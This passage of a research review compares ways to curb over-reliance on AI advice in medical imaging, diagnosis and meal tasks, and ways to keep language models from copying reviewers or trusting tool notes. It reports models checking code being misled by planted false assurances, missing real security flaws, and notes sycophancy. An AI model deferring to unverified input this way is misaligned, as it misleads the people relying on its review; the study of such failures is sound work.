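Participants had to look at a picture of a meal, pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient on three-quarters of the questions and suggested replacing a different one on the rest. For comparison, some participants had no AI, and others saw the AI's advice and explanation immediately.

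| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | No advice | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps reduced deference to wrong advice, but people using them still did much worse than people without AI on questions where the advice was wrong. The three steps did not clearly differ from one another, and making people answer first had no demonstrable advantage over making them wait.

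Overall accuracy was about the same with and without the forcing steps, so the gain when the AI was wrong must have been offset by a loss when it was right. The averages imply that, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 67% of the time with a forcing step, compared with 72% when they saw its advice immediately. A 19-point gain on the AI's mistakes and a five-point loss on its correct answers balance out when the AI is wrong about one time in five. With a more accurate AI, the same steps would lower overall accuracy, but they could still be worthwhile if following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice.

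One version of the immediate advice also displayed the AI's confidence when it was low. People who saw this did not clearly differ from those who saw only the explanation. In the DeepMind experiments, raters relied too heavily on the AI when they saw its verdict, reasoning and confidence together. Neither result supports displaying uncertainty as a remedy by itself.

Participants rated the designs with forcing steps as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also gave these designs slightly lower ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system often, but those differences could be due to chance. Participants who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose between designs by asking users which they preferred could therefore pick one that encourages deference.

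The benefit also varied with how much people enjoy demanding mental work, which Buçinca and colleagues measured with a short questionnaire. When the AI was wrong, forcing steps raised the share of answers with both the right ingredient and the best replacement from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy such work. The increase among the others was smaller and could have been due to chance, but both groups became much better at finding the right ingredient.

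### Warnings that the machine makes mistakes

A warning takes almost no effort to add. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) tested how strong one needs to be in three experiments, each with 40 people who had no training in reading mammograms. In each experiment, half the participants read a message about CAD's benefits and the other half about its risks.

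In the first experiment, the warning was a single sentence saying that CAD could cause people to miss a cancer if they used it incorrectly. The warning made no measurable difference to misses or false alarms.

The second experiment used a much stronger message, which said that people rely on the marks and fail to search properly, that the marks are often incorrect, and that participants should ignore them. When CAD had marked the wrong place, people who read this message missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms than those who read about CAD's benefits, although the statistical evidence for this drop in errors was weak. They still found as many of the correctly marked cancers. The message made no clear difference to unmarked cancers.

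Half the images in those two experiments contained a mass. When Kunar and Watson repeated the second experiment with cancer in only one image in ten, the strong message still reduced false alarms but no longer clearly reduced misses. Cancer is far rarer than that in real screening, so these results give little reason to expect such a warning to prevent missed cancers there.

The comparison may also exaggerate the warning's effect. The other group read that CAD was accurate and that they should use it, and no group read a neutral message. The praise could have caused some of the difference by making people rely on CAD more. A clinic also could not sensibly buy CAD and then tell its radiologists to ignore it. The more useful finding may be that wrong marks still increased people's errors, so they could not fully follow the instruction.

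Describing the marks as "often" incorrect does not disclose how accurate they are. Based on the counts in the experiments, about 43% of the marks were wrong when half the images had cancer, and about 80% when one in ten did. Participants did not receive these figures, so the experiments cannot show whether the figures would have helped them judge when to trust a mark.

### The wording of an alert

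Some newer software gives a verdict on the whole mammogram instead of marking an area. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested four ways of wording such verdicts with 152 students, who each searched 300 mammograms. One mammogram in ten showed a cancer, and the software was correct about two-thirds of the time.

| Message on suspicious images | Message on other images |
|---|---|
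| "Cancer Present" | None |
| "Cancer Likely" | None |
| "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

Students missed the fewest cancers when "Cancer Present" appeared on suspicious images and the other images had no message. False alarms did not clearly differ among the four versions.

An explicit all-clear seems to have been the bigger problem. When every image carried a message, students missed more cancers, and the gap between their misses on unflagged and flagged cancers (the coherence index t) was wider. A "normal" label on a mammogram, like the one in PRAIM, could have a similar effect, although the students weren't trained as radiologists and had no colleague reading the same images.

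More cautious wording did not produce better decisions. The gap was narrower with "likely" than with "present", but students were also worse at telling cancers from healthy images. When "Cancer Likely" appeared only on suspicious images, students missed more of the flagged cancers than of the unflagged ones, which Patterson and Kunar could not explain. Reducing a message's influence does not help if people then ignore it when it is right. Each version was a separate experiment with different students, so some of the differences may reflect who took part.

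### Keeping the AI's result on file

A radiologist who overrules an AI system may worry about how the decision will look if the patient turns out to have cancer. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, tested whether this worry makes radiologists more likely to defer to the AI. Radiologists at a US hospital read 90 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with lung cancer, and decided who needed a CT scan. They read the same images in four sessions at least a month apart.

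The AI was fictitious, and the researchers labelled each X-ray "Normal" or "Abnormal" themselves, making 12 of the labels wrong. In one session, they told the radiologists that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that the results would be deleted. In the last session, they again said the results would stay on file, and a box outlined the suspicious area on each "Abnormal" image. The table covers only the 12 patients whose labels were wrong.

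| Session | Cancers missed when the label was "Normal" (4 patients) | Unneeded scans when the label was "Abnormal" (8 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, suspicious area outlined | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong labels did much more harm than either change in procedure prevented. An "Abnormal" label on a whole X-ray gives the radiologist no particular spot to check and reject, and neither did the wrong categories in the Cologne study.

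The clearest benefit of showing outlines was on cancers the AI had missed, even though it had called those images normal and no outline appeared on them. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that outlines on other images saved the radiologists effort, which they could then spend on images without one. Practice could also explain the benefit, because the session with outlines always came last, after the radiologists had seen the same X-rays three times.

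The AI sessions differed by only a few decisions. The analysis included five radiologists, so each figure for missed cancers comes from only 20 decisions. Outlining the suspicious area changed about two or three of them. Deleting the results changed about two of the 40 decisions on false alarms, and its effect on missed cancers could have been due to chance. But nobody could sue the participants over a mistake, so fear of liability might have a stronger effect in a real hospital.

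Even if deleting the AI's results reduces deference, a hospital that does so cannot later check how often its radiologists followed wrong advice. Keeping those results along with each radiologist's own first answer would preserve that evidence, but it would also preserve the record of disagreement that may have made radiologists cautious.

### Reminding doctors who is responsible

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) varied responsibility more directly. They randomly assigned 105 licensed doctors to four groups and analysed the 96 who passed attention checks. Each doctor diagnosed ten written cases from the Chinese medical licensing exam, then saw a diagnosis and reasoning from GPT-5.2. If the two diagnoses differed, the doctor could revise their own.

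The control group had no rule about responsibility. One group read that the doctor had full responsibility, and another read that the doctor and the AI's developers shared it equally. In the fourth group, which Liu and Wu call "dynamic", reminders of responsibility appeared when the doctor and the AI disagreed.

| Responsibility rule | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
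|---|---|---|
| None | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Doctor fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Shared equally | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Reminders at disagreement | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Making doctors fully responsible had almost no benefit, which is a problem for any policy that relies on liability to keep them alert. Sharing responsibility equally may have made them less accurate, though that difference could be due to chance. It also made their confidence a much poorer guide to their accuracy. Reminders given when disagreements arose improved accuracy by 12.5 percentage points compared with the control group, with a plausible range of about 4 to 21 points.

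The reminders do not seem to have worked by making doctors more independent. Doctors in all four groups committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice, and these first diagnoses were about equally accurate across groups. Doctors who received reminders then agreed with the AI and changed their diagnoses more often than the control group. Doctors with equal responsibility did so about as often as those who received reminders, but ended with far fewer correct diagnoses. The reminders may have helped doctors choose which advice to follow, but the main results don't show whether this happened because they combine cases where GPT-5.2 was right with cases where it was wrong.

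The trial had only 24 doctors in each group, so it needs repeating. Liu and Wu acknowledge that the reminders could also lose their effect once doctors had seen hundreds of them. PRAIM's late warning was rare because it covered only the cases the AI rated most suspicious, whereas reminders at every disagreement might appear much more often.

### Keeping the model's judgment independent

All of these procedures are meant to protect the human reviewer's judgment. The simplest way to protect a language model's judgment is to keep the reviewer's answer out of its input. In tests by Lopez and colleagues, GPT-4o rarely reproduced doctors' lists of diagnoses unless it had seen them, which is strong evidence that withholding the answers prevents copying. The tests did not examine whether it also improves doctors' final decisions.

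Another option is to have the model commit to a judgment first. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested this with models that check code for security flaws. The models received notes from a program that analyses code, and the researchers made some of the notes false. A false assurance might claim that line 12 contains a safety check when that line only ends the function. A false alarm claims that a check is missing when it is there.

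False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, depending on the model. False alarms never clearly lowered accuracy, and sometimes raised it, because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. Reassurance, like a missing mark on a mammogram, gives the reviewer a reason to stop looking, whereas a false alarm or a false mark identifies something to examine.

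The models could usually recognise a false assurance when asked to check it. Liu and Gao asked one of them, deepseek-chat, to check each claim separately, and it rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. They then compared several ways of getting it to make these checks during its ordinary work.

In the commit-first version, deepseek-chat judged the code without the notes, then reconsidered after reading them. This raised its accuracy under false assurances by only about five points, which could be due to chance. It did help the model use true notes, which had otherwise barely improved its accuracy. Liu and Gao tried this version only on the data they used to develop their methods, so these results are provisional.

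Checking the notes separately worked better. The model compared every note with the code in one request, then made the final judgment in a second request that listed the notes it had found to contradict the code. On new code, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%, without lowering it when the notes were true. For another model, qwen-plus, the improvement was half as large and could have been due to chance. The method also doubles the number of requests.

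Instructions were much less dependable. Presenting the assurances as claims that still needed checking raised accuracy from 64% to 82% in an early test. In a repeat on different code, accuracy rose from 38% to 45%, which could have been due to chance. Liu and Gao had picked this wording as the best of four on the code used in the early test, which probably exaggerated its benefit. Other single tests of instructions against sycophancy could exaggerate benefits in the same way.

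In these experiments the models deferred to a software tool, so the results may not apply to a reviewer's opinion. A person can also argue back, and a model that has committed to an answer may still abandon it under pressure, so the system would need to store the first answer where the later conversation could not change it. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the model could not commit to an answer first because its input already included the doctor's answer.

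### How the procedures compare

The table below rates the evidence that each procedure protects someone's judgment or improves decisions. It includes blinded double reading, which has by far the most evidence from routine work but removes a human colleague's influence rather than an AI model's.

| Procedure | Whose judgment it protects | Who took part | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
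| Hide the first reader's decision from the second | Second reader's | Professionals in routine screening | Strong for less copying; mixed for finding more cancers |
| Show the machine's answer after the reviewer's | Reviewer's first judgment | Students, online workers, veterinary radiologists | Moderate for less deference; weak for better decisions |
| Show the machine's answer only on request | Reviewer's | Students, online workers | Weak; students seldom asked |
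| Make the reviewer wait for advice | Reviewer's | Online workers | Moderate for less deference; no gain in overall accuracy |
| Display the machine's uncertainty | Reviewer's, in theory | Online workers, paid raters | No benefit found |
| Give a mild warning | Reviewer's, in theory | Lay people | No benefit found |
| Tell reviewers to ignore the marks | Reviewer's, in part | Lay people | Weak; no clear drop in misses when cancers were rarer |
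| Show alerts only on suspicious images | Reviewer's, in part | Students | Weak |
| Delete the AI's result from the file | Reviewer's | Five radiologists | Very weak |
| Outline the suspicious area | Reviewer's | Five radiologists | Very weak |
| Remind doctors of responsibility at disagreement | Nobody's; may improve use of advice | 96 doctors | Moderate, from one trial with written cases |
| Keep the reviewer's answer out of the model's input | Model's | Language models given doctors' answers | Strong for less copying; untested for doctors' decisions |
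| Have the model answer before it sees the evidence | Model's | One language model | Weak; not tested with a person's opinion |
| Check each claim in a separate step | Model's | Two language models | Moderate for one model, weak for the other |
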